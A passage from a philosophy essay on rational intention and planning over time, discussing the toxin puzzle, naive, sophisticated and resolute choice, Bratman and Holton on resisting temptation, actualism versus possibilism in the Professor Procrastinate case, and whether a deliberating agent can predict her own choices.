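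MacIntosh also argues that the theory has contradictory implications. Suppose the nuclear leader could have herself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. This would greatly reduce the expected harm, so it seems she should do it. But she would then acquire an intention that Gauthier calls irrational, so it seems she shouldn't. Parfit could reply that there is no contradiction, because it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier can't easily say this, since he wanted a theory on which rational agents never need to make themselves irrational.

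In both papers, MacIntosh proposes that the agent change her desires. The leader starts out wanting to minimise all harm. She sees that she could prevent an attack more reliably if she wanted to minimise all harm except the harm of carrying out this kind of threat, so she comes to want that instead. Retaliating would then satisfy the desires she has when she acts, and she can sincerely intend it. She has no reason to revert after an attack, because reverting would go against her new desires. The person with the vial could win in the same way if she came to value drinking the toxin, once she had committed herself to it, at more than the 10,000 that the illness costs her.

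He doesn't think a fully rational agent would need drugs or hypnosis for this. People automatically come to want the means to their ends, and their beliefs change in response to evidence. He suggests that their desires would likewise change whenever changing them was the best way to get what they originally wanted.

The comparison has an important weakness. The leader's new desire has to survive the failure of the purpose for which she acquired it, whereas someone who wants a taxi to get to the dentist would stop wanting it if she learned that the dentist had closed. In this way, the leader's desire is more like a belief adopted because it is useful. Hieronymi's defendant needed to believe in the butler's innocence but could not come to believe it just by seeing the advantages. MacIntosh's proposal also changes the question. Someone who now wants to drink the toxin has an ordinary reason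 to drink it, and we still don't know what someone who doesn't want to drink it should do.

### A price of one dollar

The illness may make Kavka's conclusion look more secure than it is. Suppose instead that the agent wins a million dollars if she intends tonight to give one dollar of it back after it arrives. She will be free to keep the dollar, and nobody will think less of her if she does. Giving it back has a subsequent payoff of −1, but intending to give it back and then doing so has a global payoff of 999,999. If people can rationally intend only what will have the best subsequent payoff, she cannot rationally form this intention. It seems absurd that she should lose a million dollars because she would later do better by keeping one. If she doesn't care about a single dollar, we can raise the amount to the smallest sum she does care about.

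The example is a strong objection to any theory that makes subsequent payoffs decisive in every case. It has less force against Kavka, who claimed only that people cannot intend an act when they have substantial reasons against it. A defender of subsequent payoffs could also say that giving back the dollar is a mistake, but one that costs so little that we hardly notice it. The intuition fades as the amount rises. Few people would find it obvious that they should hand back $999,999 to end up with one dollar, although doing so also beats getting nothing.

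On one view between Gauthier's and Kavka's, global payoffs determine whether an intention is worth forming, but whether an agent can rationally form it also depends on how much control she has over her intentions. An ideal agent who could form and keep any intention at will could rationally intend to drink the toxin, while someone who knows she could never form that intention could not, and many people fall in between.

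For people in between, it may be rational to try to form the intention. Suppose someone has only a 0.001 chance of forming the intention to drink, and would drink if she formed it. Trying then has an expected value of 0.001 × 990,000 = 990, so it is worthwhile if the disvalue of the effort is less than 990. With a larger prize, a smaller chance would be enough.

This explains why an agent should sometimes try to form the intention, but Levy could accept it and still call the drinking irrational. The appeal to control also depends on why control is lacking. If a person can't form the intention because of some quirk of her psychology, her failure has no bearing on what is rational. But the person in Kavka's story fails because she believes that drinking will be irrational when the afternoon comes. If she came to agree with Gauthier that it would be rational, she might have the control she lacked.

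## Should an agent follow a plan that no longer looks best?

A plan can stop looking best even when nobody offers money for forming an intention. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a diner who enjoys wine and also wants to work after dinner. A second glass would spoil her evening's work, so she generally prefers one glass to two. Midway through dinner, with the second glass within reach, she briefly prefers to have two just this once. She has learned nothing new, and afterwards she will wish she had stopped at one.

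The diner's ranking of the options changes and then changes back, whereas the person with the vial ranks money and illness the same way throughout. In an earlier version of the example, with beer as the drink, Bratman specifies that the new preference doesn't feel compulsive (quoted in Bruxvoort's *Resolution and Resolve*, 2023). So the diner could stop at one glass. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether she should, and whether she can sensibly plan to.

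### Three ways through one tree

Suppose the diner first chooses between a restaurant and a café that doesn't serve wine. If she picks the restaurant, she then decides after her first glass whether to stop or order another. The table gives invented values for the three possible evenings.

| | Value before dinner | Value after the first glass | Value the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant, one glass, then work | 10 | 8 | 10 |
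| Restaurant, two glasses, no work | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Café, no wine, then work | 7 | no longer available | 7 |

At each choice point, a naive chooser ranks the paths still open to her by her present values and sets off on the best one. The naive diner goes to the restaurant because she values one glass and an evening's work at 10. After the first glass, she values having a second at 9 and stopping at 8, so she orders the second. By her original values, the resulting evening is worth 4.

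A sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice point and predicts what she will do there. The sophisticated diner sees that she would order the second glass, so she rules out the plan worth 10. Her remaining options are worth 4 at the restaurant and 7 at the café, so she goes to the café.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and then carries it out. The resolute diner gets an evening worth 10 by going to the restaurant and stopping after one glass, although at that moment she would rather have a second.

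If her values had stayed the same throughout dinner, all three procedures would have led her to the restaurant and to a single glass.

### Where the procedures come from

The economist Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed budget over time and gives less weight to more distant pleasures. Suppose she has 190 to spend over three years, with weights of 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after, and divides the money in proportion to the weights. She plans to spend 100, then 50, then 40. A year later she has 90 left. The second year is now the present and has a weight of 1, while the third has a weight of 0.5, so she wants to spend 60 and leave 30. Her circumstances are what she expected, but she no longer wants to follow her plan.

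Strotz proved that, in his model, a person's original plan will always still look best to her later only if each unit of delay reduces the weight she gives to future satisfaction by the same proportion. If she gives three successive years weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the second year counts twice as much as the third, whether she compares them now or a year from now.

Strotz called a consumer who overlooks the problem a spendthrift. One who notices it can bind herself, for example by joining a savings scheme that she cannot easily leave. Otherwise she can use what he called consistent planning and choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. He thought it irrational for her to follow an old plan just because it used to be the best one, since she has in effect become a different person with different weights.

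According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, the economist Peter Hammond extended this analysis beyond consumption in 1976 and gave sophisticated choice its name. Hammond's example is a man considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. He becomes an addict if he is naive, but never starts if he is sophisticated. Hammond treats preference changes caused by the agent's own earlier choices, as in this example, the same way as those that come with the passage of time.

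Under resolute choice, which Lotito also applies to this tree, the man takes the drug and then stops as planned. This is hard to accept, because in Hammond's example he is certain to become addicted, and a resolution can help only someone who will still be able to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that Ulysses doesn't meet the conditions under which resolute choice would differ from sophisticated choice, given how the Sirens' song changes his attitudes. The diner is a better test, because her preference changes but she remains in control.

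Resolute choice itself came out of a debate about risk, in which an agent's plans can fall apart without any change in her tastes. The debate concerns the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B. Independence requires her also to prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, so long as the remaining probability goes to the same third prize in both cases. Many people violate this requirement in a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox:

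| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 0.10 chance of $5 million, 0.89 chance of $1 million, 0.01 chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 0.11 chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.10 chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. To see why this causes trouble over time, we can draw each choice as a tree that starts with a chance event. With probability 0.89 the problem ends there, and the agent receives $1 million in the first tree or nothing in the second. With probability 0.11 she goes on to choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. These trees give her the same prizes and probabilities as the table.

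If she has the usual preferences, she plans to take the certain million in the first tree and to gamble in the second. But at the choice point, she has the same options in both trees. If only what lies ahead matters to her, she will choose the same way in both, so she will abandon her plan in one of them.

Defenders of expected utility theory treat this as a reason to obey the independence axiom. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, and the philosopher Edward McClennen, in a 1990 book, defended agents who violate it. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains that the later preferences of Machina's agent take account of the risks she has already borne, so they always match her plan. For example, leaving with nothing may bother her much more if she came very close to a guaranteed million. McClennen's agent lets her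 initial evaluation settle what she does later, even if she would otherwise prefer something else by then.

### What each procedure gains and loses

The advantages of naive choice are that the agent doesn't need to predict her own behavior and that each thing she does seems best to her when she does it. The disadvantage is that she can end up with the evening she ranks last both before dinner and the next morning.

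The damage can also accumulate. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, imagines a man who inherits a cellar of fine wine just before his doctor warns that he will die within a year if he keeps drinking. One more bottle would make almost no difference to his health, so each evening the best plan seems to be drinking one more and then giving up for good. A naive drinker reasons this way every evening until the cellar is empty.

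Sophistication may not help the drinker. He can foresee that he will reason the same way tomorrow, so he gives up the idea of drinking one more bottle and then stopping. But he also has to give up the idea of stopping tonight for good. If he will drink tomorrow and every later evening whatever he does now, abstaining tonight only deprives him of a bottle. Unless he can have somebody lock the cellar, he too will empty it.

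The argument for sophisticated choice is still powerful. An agent gets nothing from a plan she won't carry out, however attractive it is, so she should not let it guide her first step. The diner who goes to the café has a much better evening than her naive counterpart. But she gets 7 points instead of 10, and the only thing that keeps her from the 10 is a decision she herself would make. An agent who reasons the same way in the toxin puzzle loses the prize.

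Resolute choice secures these gains. The diner gets the evening she prefers both before and after dinner, without having to avoid restaurants or pay anyone to restrain her. Rudy-Hiller names McClennen and Gauthier as the most prominent dissenters from the usual view that an ordinary rational agent cannot win the toxin prize just by deciding to drink.

The resolute diner picks an option worth 8 to her when she could have one worth 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing against one's preferences in this way seems to contradict the notion of preference. If she cares about sticking to her plans, her preferences should already reflect that, so she isn't acting against them. If she cannot depart from her plan, she has no choice at the second point, and the tree is wrong to show one.

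A defender of resolution can accept both points and still object to the conclusion. The 9 measures how much the diner values a second glass in the middle of dinner. The dispute is over whether such a valuation should always decide what she does, and the meaning of the word "preference" can't settle that. Bermúdez (2010) identifies a harder problem. Resolute choice is compelling to someone assessing the whole course of action, but an agent deciding what to do next doesn't have that perspective.

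Many people seem to act resolutely in some settings. The economists John Hey and Luca Panaccione asked subjects to allocate a sum of money in two successive decisions, with a random event in between. They classified the majority as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few as naive. This is evidence that people can follow through on plans about risk. It is weaker evidence about the diner, because dividing money in a laboratory involves no comparable temptation. The experiment also did not test whether the resolute subjects were right to act as they did.

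### Bratman's appeal to regret

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) looks for a theory between sophistication and resolution, on which the diner can rationally stop at one glass but nobody can rationally decide to drink the toxin. Richard Holton's lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), present the argument as a conflict between two principles.

Bratman's linking principle applies to an agent who, after deliberating, rationally settles now on doing A later in certain circumstances, and who expects to have rational control over whether she does A. Such an agent will not now suppose that, in those circumstances, she should rationally abandon her intention and do something else. The control condition excludes cases such as having oneself tied to a mast, where the agent need not ask whether she should later stay there.

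The other principle, which Holton calls the standard view, is that what an agent should do depends on how she ranks her options when she acts. The diner knows that she will rank two glasses above one when the time comes. By the standard view she should then have two, so by the linking principle she cannot now rationally intend to have one.

Sophisticated choosers accept this result. Resolute choosers keep the linking principle but reject the standard view, because they judge an action by how they ranked the options when they planned. That allows the diner to stop at one, but it also allows someone to drink the toxin. It also seems to understate the agent's freedom when she acts, as if she were locked into her plan.

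Bratman's alternative is to add a no-regret condition. An agent may stick to a plan against her present ranking if she expects two things to be true at the plan's end:

1. If she has stuck to the plan, she will be glad that she did.
2. If she has not stuck to it, she will regret that.

The diner meets both conditions. The next morning she will again value one glass and an evening's work at 10, and two glasses at 4. The person with the vial meets neither. By the end of her plan, she has the million whether or not she drank the toxin that afternoon. If she drank it, her illness gained her nothing, and if she didn't, she has no reason to regret it.

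Gauthier might object that the drinker could well be glad she drank the toxin, since she is better off than if she had never formed the intention. But Bratman's condition compares carrying out the intention with abandoning it once it exists, and on that comparison she has lost 10,000.

In his 2005 paper, Bratman argues that the diner should defer to what she will think tomorrow rather than what she thinks at the table, because a planner normally identifies with the person she expects to be when the plan is complete. He adds that because stable plans are useful, an agent who reconsiders a plan should start with a presumption in its favour. Normally a present ranking against the plan overrides this presumption, and ignoring that ranking would be what Bratman calls "policy worship". But if the agent knows she would regret acting on her present ranking, it no longer overrides the presumption.

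He also gives an argument that doesn't involve regret. On his account, to value something is normally to have a policy of treating it as a reason. When the diner values a second glass "just this once", she has no such policy, only an intention about how to reason now. But her one-glass rule organises her thought and action over many evenings, so there is more reason to say that it represents where she stands.

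This second argument gives the right answer about the toxin, because most people have a settled wish to avoid illness, while the intention to drink it is a one-off. But in the diner's case, the argument depends on her having a general rule. If she had only decided to have one glass tonight, her decision and her temptation would both concern a single evening, and the argument would help her much less.

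Holton objects to the no-regret condition with the story of Yuri, who has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. He vows undying commitment to whichever one he is with, and everyone is losing trust in him. Holton thinks Yuri would clearly be rational to choose one woman and stay committed to her. Yet Yuri fails the condition whether he is naturally contented or discontented. If he is contented, he will be happy with whomever he ends up with, so he won't regret abandoning his commitment. If he is discontented, he won't be glad that he kept it.

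The example shows that an agent can be right to stand by a plan without meeting Bratman's condition, though regret may still matter. Holton suggests that it matters as a sign that the choice was a substantial mistake. On that reading, the diner should stop at one glass because a second would be a mistake, and her regret the next morning would be evidence of this. Yuri's regrets are poor evidence of a mistake because of his temperament.

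### Leaving a question closed

Holton's own solution depends on whether the agent reopens the question at all. He distinguishes two versions of the linking principle:

- **Weak link.** An agent should not form an intention if she believes that, at the time of action, she should rationally reconsider and revise it.
- **Strong link.** An agent should not form an intention if she believes that, were she to reconsider it at the time of action, she should rationally revise it.

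The strong version rules out many more intentions, because it applies even if the agent will never reconsider and has no reason to. It follows from the weak version only if we assume that an agent should always reconsider a plan when she believes that reconsidering would lead her to change it.

Holton argues against the strong version with a naval example. A ship's instruments show an attack coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. If the commander waited and calculated the attacker's exact position, he would need only one missile. But he expects further attacks that will demand his attention, so he decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. If he reconsidered at that moment, he would work out the position and save most of his missiles. It is still rational for him to form the intention and not reconsider it, because using more missiles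 saves time he expects to need for the other attacks.

The example refutes the strong version as a general principle. It also supports Holton's distinction between two ways of sticking to a plan. An agent is irrational if she reconsiders, concludes that she should change her plan and sticks to it anyway, but she may be rational if she never reconsiders, even if reconsidering would have led her to change it.

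The diner should therefore let the waiter take the bottle away without reconsidering whether to have a second glass. If she does reconsider and concludes that a second glass would be best, Holton can no longer defend her stopping. Bratman's 2005 argument is meant to cover this case, in which she has reconsidered and still wonders whether to keep to her rule. Most people who have resisted a drink have probably thought about it at some point, so the case Bratman addresses is the more common one.

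It may also seem odd that a passing thought could make a rational abstainer irrational. Holton replies that reconsidering takes more than that. An abstainer can notice the bottle, or even want a drink, without reopening the question of what to do.

The naval example helps less with the toxin. The commander saves time by not reconsidering, but it takes only a moment to see that drinking the toxin will no longer earn anything. Holton allows that people may by nature be unable to form the intention to drink, but he doesn't think it follows that forming it would be irrational. He asks how we would bring up children in a world full of toxin cases. We already teach them not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. Presumably we would teach them to treat intentions to drink toxins the same way.

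In such a world the training would certainly be worthwhile. But Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies here too, since a habit can be worth having even if it sometimes leads a person to act irrationally. To answer Parfit, Holton must also claim that leaving a question closed is itself rational on an occasion when reopening it would have no downside.

### A toxin case without regret

The philosopher Edward Hinchman objects to Bratman's condition for the opposite reason to Holton's. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he describes an agent who meets the condition but who, he thinks, still cannot intend to drink the toxin.

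The billionaire makes his usual offer, but this agent is due to give an important lecture the next afternoon. She has just thought of a serious objection to her argument and needs all her attention for it. The toxin won't take effect until the evening, but reconsidering whether to drink it would distract her and damage the lecture. Suppose the illness is as bad for her as losing 10,000, as before, and the distraction is as bad as losing 50,000. Once the prize has arrived, she loses less if she drinks without thinking about it than if she reconsiders and decides not to drink.

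So she can expect to be content if she follows through and to regret it if she doesn't, because reconsidering will have spoiled her lecture. This satisfies both parts of the no-regret condition. Holton's weak link doesn't rule out the intention either, since she expects that it will be rational not to reconsider. Hinchman once thought that she could form the intention, but he changed his mind.

He now thinks the case contains two toxin puzzles. We could replace the lecture with a second billionaire who pays her another million if she keeps her intention, without reconsidering, until noon. She would then form the intention for one reward and keep it for another, and she would see no reason to drink in either case. He argues that if a reward cannot get her to form the intention, it cannot get her to keep it either.

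He thinks she confuses two expectations. She expects that it will be reasonable not to reconsider her decision, but to intend to drink the toxin, she would have to expect that it will be reasonable to follow through on that particular intention. If she instead decides at midnight not to drink, she can leave that decision closed too, and have an undisturbed morning without getting ill. So the lecture gives her a reason to stick with whatever she has decided, but no reason to decide to drink the toxin.

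The example is weaker if she fails to drink simply because she forgets, without any distraction, since it isn't obvious why she would regret that. Hinchman suggests imagining that she cares enormously about following through on intentions she hasn't carefully reconsidered. But then she has an ordinary reason to drink, much like the person with a heroic commitment to her intentions whom Mele excluded from the puzzle, and she might be able to form the intention after all. The objection is more convincing if we set forgetting aside and compare only drinking with reconsidering.

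Hinchman agrees with Bratman that the agent's later point of view matters, but differs on what she should look for from it. Someone who follows through on an intention without deliberating again is trusting the earlier self who formed it. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017) explains the stability of intentions by the aim of avoiding "trust-regret", the regret of someone whose trust in herself has failed. The next morning, the diner can see that her earlier self judged the evening well. The lecturer may be relieved that she kept her mind on her work, but her relief does not vindicate a decision to swallow poison.

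### Do resolutions give reasons?

Treating a resolution as just another reason would be simpler, but it would be the kind of bootstrapping that Gauthier's critics object to. For example, if the diner's resolution raised the value of stopping at one glass from 8 to 10, she would compare 10 with 9 and stop.

Bratman and Holton both avoid this. For Bratman, a prior policy sets a burden of proof that a challenge has to meet, but adds nothing to the reasons on either side. Holton, as Bruxvoort reports, takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions: one to do something, and another not to let the first be deflected. The second intention entrenches the first in response to reasons for not reconsidering, such as the agent's knowledge that her judgement will be poor when she is tempted, but it creates no new reason for the act.

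Hinchman makes a stronger claim in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017). He argues that an agent who forms an intention makes it rational by her own lights to follow through, even if she would abandon the intention if she deliberated again. In his view, she commits herself partly by expecting to be "swept along" later by a story about herself that she is already part of. This fits the experience of being in the middle of a long project. However, a diner could also be swept along by a story in which she is the life of the party, so we still need to know which stories she should trust.

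Other philosophers doubt that resolutions of Holton's kind would work. Alida Liberman asks why a temptation that can undermine the first intention wouldn't undermine the second as well. Someone might resolve to turn off the television and write a paper, but still badly want to know what happens in the next episode. This desire seems to give him a reason to watch it, and therefore to reconsider his intention to work. But then he seems to have an equally strong reason to drop his intention not to reconsider.

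Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. She thinks this desire can outlast temptation because it is independently supported by the agent's wish to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. An effective agent also doesn't keep every resolution. For example, a runner who follows her training plan too rigidly is likely to get injured or burn out.

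Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that isn't tempted in the first place. This may be good long-term advice, but it doesn't help the diner who has a glass in front of her tonight. Liberman's argument also proves less than it seems to, because he assumes that the agent is already weighing up what the temptation has to offer. Holton's second intention is supposed to work, if it works at all, by stopping her before she starts to compare the apparent reasons.

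An agent may fail to carry out a plan even without reconsidering it. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes a morning when he has decided to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers some e-mails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a new book and reformats his bibliography. By twenty to twelve, he has added one paragraph and a footnote. He never changes his mind about writing. Each diversion seems compatible with his decision, because the decision doesn't settle exactly what he has to do at any given minute.

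Schwenkler calls this *temptation to violation* and argues that Bratman and Holton overlook it because they consider only decisions that specify exactly what the agent must do. Refusing to reconsider doesn't protect against it, because the agent acts against her decision without giving it up. It can affect prohibitions too. Someone who has given up drinking on weekday evenings may tell himself that a small glass isn't really drinking. The diner's rule is more precise, but it still doesn't specify the size of the glass.

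## May a planner treat its own later choices as facts to predict?

The sophisticated diner goes to the café because she predicts that she would order a second glass at the restaurant. But she could stop at one, so she is treating her own free choice as a fact to predict. Philosophers have long debated whether an agent should do this, using the case of Professor Procrastinate from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). An editor asks Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, but if he accepted, he would never write the review, because he would keep choosing to put it off even though nothing prevented him from writing it.

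Suppose the possible outcomes have these values:

| What Procrastinate does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, and someone less qualified writes it | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

### What he would do and what he could do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, including what he would freely do afterwards. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so they think Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists think he should do whatever belongs to the best course of action he could complete over his life. That course is worth 10 and begins with accepting, so they think he should accept. Both sides agree that he could write the review but wouldn't, and they disagree about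 whether the fact that he wouldn't affects what he should do.

Possibilism is hardest to accept when a broken commitment would be disastrous. Suppose that accepting and not writing is worth −1,000 instead of 0. Possibilists still think Procrastinate should accept, although he wouldn't write if he did. They can add that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write. This is sensible advice, but a possibilist who gives it has admitted that Procrastinate needs to predict whether he will write when he answers the editor.

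A friend who knew Procrastinate well would also tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that good advice can be false. If a child who always does the opposite of what he's told ought to turn right, we should tell him to turn left. This comparison helps less when Procrastinate has to advise himself, because he can't usefully tell himself something he believes is false.

Christopher Woodard argues that possibilism looks even less plausible when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In his example, Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and fly, but she is afraid of flying and would not board, so Woodard thinks she shouldn't buy the ticket. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intuitions about such cases are mixed. Gauthier and McClennen denied that a rational agent must settle for less because of what will look attractive later.

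The main objection to actualism is that it excuses wrongdoing the agent can foresee and avoid. Procrastinate escapes an obligation to write the review just because he is disposed to shirk it. In a more extreme case, a murderer could easily kill nobody, but if he doesn't kill one person today, he will freely kill ten tomorrow. Actualists have to conclude that he should kill one person today, although the victim's family would hardly accept "otherwise I would have killed ten" as a justification.

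Jackson and Pargetter soften this result by relating each obligation to a set of options. Of the things Procrastinate can do right now, he ought to decline, but of the longer courses of action open to him, he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline. The argument is sound, but it commits them to holding that he ought to accept and write although it is false that he ought to accept. It also gives him two conflicting answers about how to reply to the editor.

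Possibilists can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could give to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and both courses would be equally good. In fact, he will give only if he reads Singer first. Since one of the best courses he could complete includes the video games, possibilists must permit him to play them, even though he will then give nothing.

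### What he can secure now

A middle view, which Douglas Portmore calls securitism, counts as options only the courses of action that an agent could ensure by what he intends now, and only if he may permissibly have the attitudes behind those intentions. The verdict on Procrastinate then depends on why he wouldn't write the review. Perhaps his resolve would give way next month whatever he decided today. Or perhaps a sincere decision today would be enough to get the review written, but if he accepted, he would not intend to write it.

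| | His resolve would fail whatever he decided | A sincere decision would work, but he wouldn't make one |
|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept and write |

Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith), who devised the original Procrastinate case, used a driving example to show why present choices need different treatment. Jones is behind a slow truck in a tunnel and is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic. Her best option is to stay in her lane at her present speed. If we hold fixed that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because that would disrupt traffic less. If we hold fixed that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she follows both pieces of advice, she will hit the truck. Goldman concluded that when we advise an agent about what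 to do at a given moment, we shouldn't hold fixed what she is freely doing at that moment.

Securitism still excuses an agent whose bad dispositions are strong enough to defeat any intention he forms now. It can also give odd verdicts about the future, as in a case adapted from Jacob Ross. Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers will corrupt her. Five years from now she will be able to refrain from killing anyone, yet no intention she forms today would ensure that she does. The best she can secure today is killing one person instead of two. On Portmore's view, it is permissible as of today for her to kill one person in five years, but when the day comes, she ought to kill nobody. A securitist can reply that Sally should plan around her future self as she would around anyone else. That gives her good reason to take precautions today, but it does little to show that the future killing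 is permissible.

In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen (2016) try to keep the benefits of both actualism and possibilism by positing two moral "oughts". An agent in Procrastinate's position would still need to know which "ought" should settle his answer to the editor.

These views usually assume there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. If he has only a probability p of writing the review once he accepts, accepting has an expected value of 10p, and he should accept if p is greater than one half. To use this rule, he has to assign a probability to his own free choice, and some decision theorists think a deliberating agent cannot do that.

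### Predicting the choice one is making

The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the claim. On the weak version, an agent choosing among options assigns none of them a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend, she assigns them no probabilities at all.

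Their main arguments rely on betting. Suppose someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, so we can take her probability for rain to be 0.45. Spohn argues that this method fails for her own acts. Suppose staying at home is worth 4 more to her than going for a walk, and consider two bets that she will go for a walk:

- **A bet that costs 10 and pays 15.** If she takes the bet and walks, she gains 5, which more than makes up for the 4 she gives up. She should take it.
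- **A bet that costs 4 and pays 6.** She would gain only 2 by winning, so she should refuse it and stay at home.

Both bets cost two-thirds of their payout, so the odds are the same, yet she accepts one and refuses the other. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, and we can't infer from it how likely she thinks the walk is.

Levi argues that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between, because doing so would leave principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Suppose she values an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of television at 6, and someone offers her a bet that pays 5 if she reads. Even if the bet costs 4.90, she can take it, read, and end up with 10.10. She should therefore pay anything up to 5, which gives her a betting rate of 1 and makes her certain that she will read. Levi also holds that an act isn't available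 to an agent who is certain she won't do it, so television is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every decision.

Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. The walker should pay 10 for her bet only if she is sure that she would then go for the walk, since otherwise she might lose the 10. But if she is certain that she will do whatever is best, she already assigns some of her options a probability of 0 or 1, which even the weak version forbids. Against Levi, he points out that someone may be willing to take a bet and read, as a package, but not to take the bet alone. He compares her to a motorist who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't accelerate if she weren't sure she would change lanes.

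Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that there is no room for such doubts. If the reader is deliberating, taking the bet and reading is a single option under her control. If we consider the bet alone, we are imagining someone who isn't deciding whether to read.

Rabinowicz agrees that if probabilities simply were betting rates, a deliberating agent would have none for her options. But he thinks the method of measurement is at fault, because offering her a bet gives her a new motive and so changes the probability the bet was meant to measure. His conclusion is more plausible, since a person can be fairly sure that she will read tonight even if nobody could bet with her about it without affecting what she does.

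Spohn and Levi also think that such probabilities would be useless. If someone is deciding whether to get up, the fact that she will probably stay in bed is no reason for or against staying there. Levi accepts that she could coherently have a probability for staying in bed, but he calls it a "useless epiphenomenon" with respect to her deliberation. Rabinowicz thinks it could help her decide which options deserve her time and help explain cases in which her credences shift during deliberation. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, suggests many other theoretical roles for it. None of these roles makes the probability of an act a reason to perform it, so Spohn and Levi are right about the person in bed.

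### Predicting a later choice

Procrastinate's situation is different, because he is deciding today whether to accept and would decide next month whether to write. Levi allows an agent to predict her own later choices the same way she predicts other people's.

An overall probability for a later choice can imply a probability for the choice being made now. Suppose Procrastinate thinks he has a 0.1 chance of writing the review if he accepts and no chance if he declines. If he also put his overall chance of writing it at 0.05, his chance of accepting would have to be 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. But he doesn't need the overall figure. He can work out that accepting is worth 1 and declining is worth 5 using only his 0.1 chance of writing if he accepts.

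A bet on a later act gives the agent a motive to perform it, so the betting arguments might seem to rule out predictions of later choices too. Rabinowicz considers a way around this, using an imagined bet that the agent forgets as soon as she makes it. Such a bet could measure her expectations about next month without changing what she does then. It wouldn't work for a choice she makes at the same moment as the bet, because she would have no time to forget.

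Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that even certainty about a choice needn't interfere with making it. A player who predicts that she will lose a match uses evidence to answer whether she will lose, while a player who decides to throw the match uses reasons for losing to answer whether to lose. The same person can have both answers, though neither can replace the other.

In Hieronymi's examples, the prediction is welcome. In one, a woman hasn't yet made up her mind about adopting a child, but her best friend, whose judgement she trusts, is confident that she will decide to adopt. She doesn't have to forget the prediction as she comes to see the reasons for adopting. If anything, she becomes more confident that her friend knows her well.

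Hieronymi explains this by separating what is certain from what is beyond the agent's influence. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness, which is uncertain even though no decision of hers can change it. The adoption may be certain and still depend on the agent's decision. Procrastinate would therefore be mistaken to infer from his prediction that the review was beyond his influence.

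### Prediction and responsibility

Even if Procrastinate is entitled to predict that he won't write, he might be using the prediction to avoid responsibility. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White (2021) imagines a man who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The man agrees that saving it would be better but insists that he is only making a prediction. Berislav Marušić would call this epistemic evasion, because the man uses evidence to settle a question that he ought to settle by deciding.

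White thinks predicting one's own later choices isn't always evasive. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A kind conversation would be best, but experience suggests she would say something cruel, which would be worse than sending an e-mail. She can't settle the matter by resolving to be kind, because she would probably abandon the resolution once they were talking. She can admit this and still accept that she would be responsible for any cruelty. White concludes that she may send the e-mail.

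But he doesn't think expected value settles every such case. A friend has trusted Pierre with an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when doing so will make him popular. Since he would betray his friend anyway, expected value can favour revealing the secret now, just as it favours the e-mail.

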